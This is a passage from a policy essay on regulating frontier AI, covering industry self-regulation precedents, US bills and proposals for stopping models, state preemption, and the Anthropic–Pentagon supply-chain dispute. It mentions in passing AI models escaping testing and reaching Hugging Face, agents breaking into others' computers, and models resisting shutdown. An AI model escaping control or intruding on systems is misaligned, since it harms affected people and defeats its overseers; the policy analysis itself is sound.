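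Congress replaced this system in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be certified accountants. The board writes the standards for audits of public companies, inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine or bar them. It gets most of its money from fees on public companies, so the auditors can't cut off its funding.

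Bad audits continued, and in 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined, although they deliberately choose risky ones. KPMG hired some of the board's staff and used them to learn which of its audits would be inspected. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges over this and other misconduct. Still, the public can now read about such faults, which reviews by friendly competitors had tended to miss.

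The nuclear industry kept its self-regulation and made it much tougher. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the utilities that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, its staff visit each plant with experienced engineers from other utilities and grade it. INPO doesn't make the grades public, but it reveals them to the industry's chief executives as a group, and the industry's insurer uses them to set premiums.

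INPO also worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of the institute, describes how much that power mattered at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but little changed. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A scathing letter from INPO then helped force out the utility's top executives.

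Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at American reactors over the following two decades. INPO probably contributed, but the Commission was tightening its own rules at the same time, so nobody can say how much. Both bodies also missed serious problems. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid down to a thin inner lining.

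| Condition | Auditors before 2002 | Nuclear operators after 1979 | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they compete for customers? | Yes | Hardly; most had a local monopoly | Yes, fiercely |
| Does one company's failure hurt the rest? | Not much; rivals took over Andersen's clients | Yes; another meltdown could have closed every plant | Partly; it could bring new rules for all, but customers can switch |
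| Who inspects? | A rival firm | Institute staff and engineers from other plants | Evaluators whom the developer usually chooses |
| Can a public agency stop the dangerous activity? | The SEC could bar auditors but left quality mostly to the profession | Yes, and it did | The EU can restrict models; the US has improvised |

The first two rows, competition and shared danger, seem to matter most. A nuclear utility lost nothing by telling another how to avoid an accident, and it could lose its own reactors if the other didn't listen. Utilities had almost no equivalent of the example's extra $6 billion for racing, and a disaster would have cost them an enormous amount.

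AI developers are more like the auditors. A body like INPO could still help them share what they learn from break-outs, especially if reports to it were confidential. But it would need to work alongside a regulator with the power to stop a model.

### An industry body with a public supervisor

American stockbrokers have a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) that combines elements of both models. Thomas (2026) proposes one for AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

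Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending to join the self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes every major developer except xAI, would become the SRO. Each member would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approved. Members' fees would fund the SRO, so it could offer market salaries.

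The board would write the rules, and the agency could change them. For example, a developer whose model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk would have to run further specified tests before release, and add safeguards or hold the model back if the results were inadequate. If the developer released the model anyway, the SRO could suspend the model and fine the developer, or in an extreme case bar it from operating. The agency might sue if the SRO did nothing.

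This would solve the problem in the payoff table, because membership is compulsory and the statute would protect members from antitrust claims. The worry is that members would run the body for their own benefit, as dealers did at the NASD. Thomas accepts that an AI body might have only a dozen members, each with great influence, compared with more than 3,000 at the brokers' organisation. To guard against this, he proposes independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He also thinks a dozen companies are easier to watch than thousands. They are, but that doesn't make their joint board any less powerful.

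Thomas would let minor changes, including updates to tests, take effect at once and let the agency suspend them afterwards. But lowering a pass mark can look minor and still matter a great deal, so it would be safer to let the SRO tighten a test immediately but require the agency's approval before it loosened one.

### Private regulators that compete

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that the government set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of some harm, and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve the outcomes, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed.

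The design suits a technology that officials struggle to understand. But the government has to know whether a private regulator is achieving the outcome, and when the outcome is "no catastrophe", several years without one prove very little. Thomas argues that officials would end up running their own tests, duplicating the work they had delegated. The market would also be very small. If one regulator served five developers of similar size, it would lose a fifth of its income by offending one of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than one by private assessors.

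*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers caused by misusing their models. They would still be liable for their own accidents, and Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from testing and starts defrauding people. This protection therefore shouldn't cover a break-out like the one that reached Hugging Face.

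Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone, whose providers don't pay for crimes that customers commit with them. The comparison is shaky, because an AI developer can at least partly train its model to refuse to help a bomb-maker, while a telephone company can't train its network to do so. Ball also notes that only about half of the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims.

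The shield may also be a weak incentive. Thomas points out that developers already give little weight to lawsuits over a catastrophe, because they would go bankrupt before paying. If so, protection from those lawsuits is worth little to them, and the incentive is weakest for the harms that most need a rule. A developer that wanted to race could decline the shield. California's legislature considered a similar bargain in SB 813 and dropped it.

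### A power to stop training

Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published an outline for a federal law on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

- Developers assess a model's risks whenever they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and report serious incidents.
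- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A developer waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to help build the next ones, except for safety work. An agency can extend the wait.
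- An agency sets capability thresholds, and a company can't train or deploy a model beyond them until its safeguards have improved to match.

This is the most complete of the proposals, and the only one from a developer's chief executive that would clearly apply to work inside the company before a product exists. Anthropic has also begun to act on it by delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research continues during the delay, and the company won't use a model for research into greater capabilities for the first 14 days after training it.

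The outline gives no values for the thresholds, so nobody can yet say whether they would stop anything. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts that the tests and audits would constrain developers. The waiting period looks especially easy to game. An engineer may use a new model to improve the software that monitors training, which counts as safety work but may also make training faster. An inspector would have to judge thousands of such uses. The power to block training is much harder to game, since a large training run is hard to hide from someone who works in the building.

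OpenAI's proposals are vaguer about enforcement. In a statement published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman called for limiting how far AI may surpass humans and raising the limit as safety methods improve. UA.News points out that they explain neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's earlier blueprint for federal law would require CAISI, the government's testing unit, to evaluate a model before release. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology, CAISI couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to finish on time, the requirement would hardly delay releases.

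### What Congress has in front of it

Congress had enacted none of these ideas by 5 December 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Senate duty-of-care bill (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Under negotiation in September, with no published text; talks then stalled | The government could block a release, and the company could challenge this in court |
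| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | In the House since June; Trahan is rewriting it | The commerce secretary could suspend development, release or internal use if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | In both houses since September | A ban on superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a new agency exists |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | Its sponsor plans to push for it in the new Congress | The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
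| Amodei's five principles | An outline, not a bill | Regulators could block training, internal use or release |

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the three House measures. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The duty-of-care bill would require the most advanced developers to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe. The commerce secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test the products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) adds that the negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would hold. Two weeks later, Cruz said the committee could take up a bill only after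 the election, because the parties hadn't agreed on one (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In November he hoped for common ground in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

That bill would depend on the meaning of "reasonable". Courts often judge what is reasonable by what other companies in the industry do, so if every developer is racing, racing would look reasonable. But judges can rule that a common practice is unreasonable. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most tugs lacked them too, because a whole industry may be less careful than it should be. Congress should write that principle into the duty instead of relying on courts to apply it.

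The Sanders–Casar bill avoids the word "reasonable", but its definition of "superintelligence" is a problem. Crowell & Moring report that the criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. METR has already found AI speeding up Anthropic's research, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into other people's computers. The bill may therefore ban existing models if meeting any one criterion is enough, but if a model has to meet all of them, developers could make their models much more capable before the ban applied.

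Supporters of the ban can reply that a vague ban on something potentially fatal is better than a precise rule that comes too late. That would be persuasive if the ban covered every serious competitor. A permanent American ban with no foreign equivalent would give competitors outside it the largest gains, and Amodei rejects a pause mainly because of such gains. A temporary pause that ended when an agency was ready would be easier to defend, and the bill's pause on advanced development roughly fits that description.

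Whether government rules replace self-regulation may depend more on politics than on the merits. Reuters reported in September that Trump had suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

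### The case for self-policing

Trump prefers that companies police themselves, and he said in September that existing laws gave the government adequate tools. The White House sent Congress a legislative framework in March, but the aims AP lists for it concern child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, free speech and education about AI, and don't include preventing a catastrophe.

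Self-regulation has some advantages. The White House Accord brought six competitors to the same commitments in one afternoon, while senators have negotiated for months without publishing a text. Voluntary rules are also easy to correct. David Sacks has mocked Dario Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

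A promise without a penalty does not change the first payoff table, so Alder still gains $3 billion by breaking it. The chemical industry's voluntary programme had the same weakness with pollution. The Accord may make violations easier to see, which would help a later law, but by itself it mostly restrains companies that were already inclined to be careful.

### Are the largest developers writing the rules for themselves?

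Since 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, in which companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. The charge is usually that a leading company asks for costly rules because smaller rivals can't afford them.

That version doesn't fit frontier AI well. Thomas observes that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so compliance costs add little to the barrier to entry. Amodei would exempt smaller companies. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 also proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that a company couldn't shop for the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have little need to give up choosing its own evaluator.

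In a more worrying kind of capture, companies ask for a regulator and then make it hard for the regulator to act. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

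Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could halt a model's development, release or internal use. No other agency would have that power. Companies could pay their evaluators directly. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the draft and called its policies "sensible".

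Anthropic had lost two models for over two weeks in June to an order that no judge had reviewed, so it had a legitimate reason to want a court involved. But under this draft, officials probably couldn't have stopped OpenAI's tests after the first warnings, because nothing visible in June pointed to a billion dollars of damage. The draft is also much weaker than the essay Amodei published the following month, in which regulators could block training for an "unacceptable" risk. When a company's private draft differs from its public principles, legislators should ask which one its lobbyists will support in committee.

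UA.News reports a defence by the economist Alex Tabarrok, who says that real capture happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument over AI is public. But the argument over this draft became public only because somebody leaked the text.

Legislators can't write good rules without the developers, who know the most about their models. But legislators can prevent developers from setting the thresholds, publish every draft that a company submits, and check whether a company's proposed rule would have constrained that company in a recent case. Anthropic's draft does poorly on the last check, and so does OpenAI's blueprint, because of its deadline.

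### Federal law and state law

If Congress passes a law, it has to decide whether that law will *preempt*, or displace, state laws. Technology companies complain that different rules in each state are expensive to follow. California, New York and Illinois passed their own laws while Congress didn't act, and most Democrats don't want to give up those laws for something weaker.

Proposals differ on how far federal law should override state AI laws. In June Trahan and Obernolte proposed blocking state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that their plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues, but Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. The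 Senate bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. Anthropic's draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, though one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise the draft after it leaked. Amodei now says that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and shouldn't weaken the right to sue.

For most duties, a national minimum that states can exceed seems right. A developer that must report an incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. The companies affected are few and very rich, so the cost of reading several statutes is a weak reason to cancel existing protections. State laws can also have much of the effect of a national rule, because a developer that wants customers in California has to follow California law wherever it is based.

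Orders to stop a model are different because a state that blocked a training run would in effect decide for the whole country, and two states could impose incompatible conditions. Congress could reasonably reserve that power for a federal agency while letting a state ask a federal court to make the agency consider the evidence. But Congress shouldn't remove the states' powers before the agency has the staff and authority to use its own. A preemption clause could take effect when the agency completes its first evaluations and lapse if Congress stops funding them.

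## Limits on the intervening authority

An agency with the power to stop dangerous training runs could also use it against a company the president dislikes. In 2026 Anthropic accused the US government of something similar, after refusing to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for two purposes. Two courts heard the dispute and reached opposite results, so it is a good test of which limits restrain an authority that resists them.

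### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

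On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a *supply chain risk*, a designation that keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to the military and indispensable to it.

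Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

The government disliked a decision that Anthropic's internal controls had produced, but nobody claimed that the controls had failed. This was therefore a policy disagreement, as in Tameside, though an unusual one because the government wanted Anthropic to be less cautious.

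### Two courts and two statutes

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on the military's national security systems | Section 4713, from a 2018 law on supply chains |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
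| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes, and Anthropic had none | No |
| Milder measures | Hegseth said none would work but discussed none | Hegseth could choose a "clean break" |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it before the designation | Notice afterwards was enough |
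| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Judge Lin set aside the designation and the wider boycott | The exclusion stands |

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the statute in her case, but its own case depended on the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, however good its intentions. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". That is a serious worry for an army, because a soldier can't renegotiate a usage policy during an attack.

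Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the neighbouring terms, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. A company that openly enforces a restriction isn't deceiving anyone. Her reading seems better, because Congress would hardly have needed to mention sabotage if every design choice already counted. The majority's reading is also very broad. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that it could cover a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay, or one that can send out updates.

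On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The case was still open that month, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, the government had 60 days to appeal the final judgment.

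### Is dropping a supplier an override?

When the Pentagon stops using Claude, it is choosing its own software, and Anthropic still decides what to sell to everyone else. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could pick any supplier, and her order leaves it free to decline Anthropic's products by lawful means (National Law Review, 2026).

But she distinguished between the contractual power a government has as a customer and the sovereign power it has over the public. Hegseth's announcement used sovereign power. It would have stopped a company that makes boots for the army from using Claude to do its accounts. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed this. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least ten times the value of the Pentagon agreement, which suggests that the government was doing much more than choosing a supplier.

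The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is narrower. It bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but not in their other work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that it doesn't shut Anthropic out of the rest of the government. The exclusion by itself isn't an override, because Anthropic can keep its two restrictions and lose the Pentagon business.

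The label may still work like an override on other companies. Henderson expected Anthropic's replacement to face a choice between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and risking the same label. If every developer then gives way, the Pentagon will in effect have written the industry's usage policy. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions. That would have been the clearest override, but he never carried it out.

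### A law that covers the order

An official needs a statute that authorises the specific action he wants to take. That requirement was enough to defeat the boycott, because section 3252 covers certain sensitive systems and contains nothing about contractors' other business.

American courts have become stricter about whether an agency has the power it claims, partly because of the *major questions doctrine*. This doctrine requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), after the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to move the country's electricity away from coal. An agency that used a general consumer-safety law to halt every large training run would probably face the same objection.

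The major questions doctrine less clearly restrains officials who invoke national security. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never applied it in that field. In February 2026 six justices struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law, but only three of them relied on the doctrine.

The other change came with *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading of an ambiguous statute themselves. For the previous forty years, they had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading. The change should help a developer when an agency stretches an old law. However, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit construed ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was involved. This is in tension with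 *Loper Bright*, and it would remove much of the protection in AI cases, where the government can nearly always cite national security.

Requiring clear authority can keep an agency from acting on a new danger that no statute mentions, and Congress writes laws slowly. It also leaves generalist judges to decide what technical terms mean. Congress can reduce both problems by naming the activities an agency may stop, such as training, internal use and release, and expressly letting the agency set the thresholds. *Loper Bright* still allows that kind of delegation.

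### A chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away a protected interest without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. Courts decide how much process a company gets under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge argued that he should have had a hearing before his disability payments stopped. The Supreme Court held that a hearing afterwards was enough, because officials decided such cases mostly on written medical evidence and he could recover the money if he won.

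The judges weighed three factors, which would apply to a ban on an AI model roughly as follows.

| Factor | In a model ban |
|---|---|
| The private interest | Revenue, customers and reputation, some of which the developer can't recover |
| The risk of a mistake, and how far more procedure would reduce it | High if officials rely on a disputed technical claim that the developer could correct |
| The government's interest, including the burden of more procedure | Very strong if harm could occur during the hearing, and weak if nothing will happen for weeks |

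Judges don't put numbers on these factors, but an example shows why timing matters. Suppose a 30-day ban would cost a developer €20 million a day. Officials ban a harmless model one time in five if they don't hear from the company first, and a three-day written exchange would halve that rate. Holding the exchange would then save an average of €60 million in mistaken bans. If leaving the model online does an average of €10 million of harm a day, the three-day delay costs €30 million, so the exchange is worth holding.

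Issuing the ban at once and completing the exchange by the third day is better still. This saves €54 million, because officials can lift a mistaken ban for the remaining 27 days, and it doesn't delay the ban. But a review that ends on day 30 saves nothing. So a legislature can let officials act first in an emergency without giving up much accuracy, as long as the hearing follows within days.

Anthropic's review took much longer. The Pentagon sent its supporting material on 19 March, the company replied, and Hegseth upheld his decision on 3 June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The D.C. Circuit held that any failure to give earlier notice was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case and lost. That reasoning would excuse nearly any official who denies someone a hearing and later rejects the complaint himself.

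The claim of urgency was also weak. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its own systems, so it could have taken a week to consider a reply from Anthropic. Five weeks before its ruling, the same court had held that the government should have shown Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, the unclassified evidence and let it respond before labelling it a Chinese military company. Judge Lin relied on that decision and saw no reason to give an American company less protection.

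### What the developer says in public

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a developer for its opinions, even if they could lawfully take the same measure for another reason. Both courts agreed that Amodei's advocacy was protected speech and that the government's action had hurt Anthropic, but they disagreed about whether the speech had caused the action.

The D.C. Circuit noted, in a passage that Reason reproduces, that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety from its founding until the dispute without any reprisal. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons in democracies, and it acted only when he refused its term.

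Judge Lin looked at the wording and breadth of the measures. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the Pentagon had complained in its risk memorandum of hostility in the press. The day after the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, though officials don't normally seek contracts with a company they consider a potential saboteur.

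The timeline doesn't show whether officials were responding to the refusal or to the criticism, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the government in the same statement. The breadth of the boycott is better evidence, because a failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude but not why it would forbid a contractor's unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit wasn't reviewing the boycott, so it could set Hegseth's language aside more easily. In any later case, it would be useful to ask whether officials would have done the same to a company that refused the same term without public comment.

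Another rule limits *prior restraint*, an order that prevents publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are extremely reluctant to allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after about six months because similar information had appeared elsewhere.

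This rule would apply directly to an order against publishing a safety researcher's paper. Its application to model weights is less clear. In 1999 a federal appeals court treated the source code of an encryption program as speech, though it later withdrew the opinion. A developer's claim that weights are speech would be weaker, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while nobody reads billions of weights. An order is easier to defend if it concerns what a model can do, such as breaking into computers, than if it concerns the views in its answers.

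Free-speech rules will sometimes protect information that helps an attacker, but they needn't make every emergency order impossible. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court quickly and prove its case there, and allowed only a brief ban before the court ruled. A regulator that wanted to delay the publication of model weights could follow the same procedure without waiting for judges to decide whether weights are speech.

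### Would something milder work?

European courts ask whether an official measure is *proportionate*. It must be capable of achieving a legitimate aim, and officials must choose the least burdensome measure that would work. Even then, the harm it causes must not be out of proportion to the benefit.

The test is less strict than it sounds when officials face scientific uncertainty. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, because bacteria resistant to it might spread to people. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. Pfizer, which made the drug, challenged the ban and lost in 2002. The court said that officials can act before they have full proof, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. It also said that officials who reject expert advice must answer it with reasoning of equal scientific quality. This standard seems about right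 for AI, because it would let the European Commission restrict a model on incomplete evidence but not on a hunch.

Both American supply-chain statutes contain part of the European test, because they let officials exclude a supplier only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The Pentagon had several such measures to consider. It could have let the contract end, kept Claude out of weapons systems while analysts went on using it, or checked specifically for refusals in the tests it runs on each new version before installing it.

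Judge Lin found that Hegseth had only repeated the statutory phrase. His six letters to congressional committees were identical, and none discussed an alternative, although the law required them to. The D.C. Circuit accepted that examining every contractor's use of Claude would be slow, expensive and uncertain. That is a fair reason to reject one alternative, but not the others.

Looking for milder measures takes time, and officials may try several that fail. But writing the alternatives down means the authority has another order ready if a court strikes down its preferred one.

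### Who writes the reasons

An authority should write its reasons before it decides, and publish them. Under American administrative law, judges assess an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time and reject contrived explanations. The EU treaties require institutions to state their reasons.

In Anthropic's case, Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, before the government had set out its reasons. Michael's four-page memorandum, the government's entire analysis, is dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed on Tuesday. The government's argument then changed during the lawsuit. On 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but by 24 March he was writing only about the risk from future versions.

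Publishing reasons can reveal secrets, and officials who expect a lawsuit may write for the judge instead of saying what worries them. Secrecy was no obstacle in this case, because the government later filed its entire record on the public docket. Vagueness harms contractors, who have to guess what they may use. Steptoe reported in October that the Pentagon still hadn't posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly, and that it had suggested the ban might reach systems unconnected with any contract.

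It also matters who writes the risk assessment. The Pentagon's regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic over the usage restrictions. His office said it had taken over such assessments because of its expertise in AI. Even if that is true, a negotiator who can declare the other side a national security risk has a large advantage and some temptation to use it.

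Competitors make equally poor judges. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), an Alabama board of independent optometrists wanted to revoke the licences of optometrists who worked for a chain, and the Supreme Court agreed that the board's members had too much to gain to judge the case. An AI authority could have a similar interest if its officials held shares in a developer, hoped to work for one, or ran a government laboratory that needed the same chips and researchers. The solution is to have somebody outside the buying office assess the risk, although that person will know less about how the military uses the model.

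### Officials who misunderstand the technology

In his memorandum, Michael warned of "backdoors" through which Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not dispute, that once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company has no access to it and can't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

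The D.C. Circuit relied instead on future versions of Claude, because the Pentagon can't keep using an old model forever. That argument is sound, since Anthropic could train new refusals into Claude, but this problem would develop slowly and testing might catch it. The memorandum described a sudden problem that testing couldn't catch.

Judges, too, can misjudge technical evidence. The courts also disagreed about an episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some requests. Judge Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version instead of the one for government work, and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. Steptoe's summary of the D.C. Circuit's ruling lists refusals at one agency among the evidence that made Hegseth's fears reasonable.

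Developers understand their models much better than governments do, but they also earn money from releasing them. Some people conclude from the knowledge gap that governments shouldn't overrule developers at all, but a regulator can narrow the gap by hiring engineers, borrowing them from universities, or appointing outside testers who don't work for a competitor. If it depends on the developers for its staff and information, it again risks being captured by them.

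The Pentagon could easily have avoided this problem by sending Anthropic the factual part of the memorandum before signing and asking what was wrong with it. A regulator can do this even if it keeps its conclusions confidential. A regulator that can't yet judge a model's dangers can still establish simpler facts, such as whether the company's safety committee has the power to stop a release.

### Courts that act in time

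All these limits work only if someone can enforce them. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March, and Judge Lin suspended the measures 17 days later. The D.C. Circuit declined to do so in April, weighing the financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, and took 200 days to reach a final ruling. A company of Anthropic's size can survive that delay, but a smaller developer might go bankrupt before it won.

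Judicial review also carries risks, because a judge who suspends a justified order leaves the public exposed, perhaps for months. Judge Lin limited the risk by leaving the Pentagon free to use another supplier. A court reviewing a safety order could similarly keep a model's most dangerous function switched off while allowing the rest of the model back into use.

How much judges should defer is a harder question. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, agrees that national security concerns don't rule out judicial review, but thinks Judge Lin deferred too little and undervalued the military's need for certainty when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The military is entitled to that certainty, but it can get it by buying from another supplier. Judges have the most reason to defer on predictions, such as how an enemy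 would exploit a flaw. They have less reason to defer on whether officials considered an alternative or told the company what it was accused of, because they can check both in the documents.

### The danger of the power to stop AI

Even a lawful and well-reasoned power to halt AI developers could be abused. A president could delay the models of a company that criticises him and approve those of one that supports him. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" company and threatened it with criminal consequences if it didn't help while the government phased out its technology. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. There is no proof that politics decided who got the work, but events would look similar if the government were rewarding loyalty.

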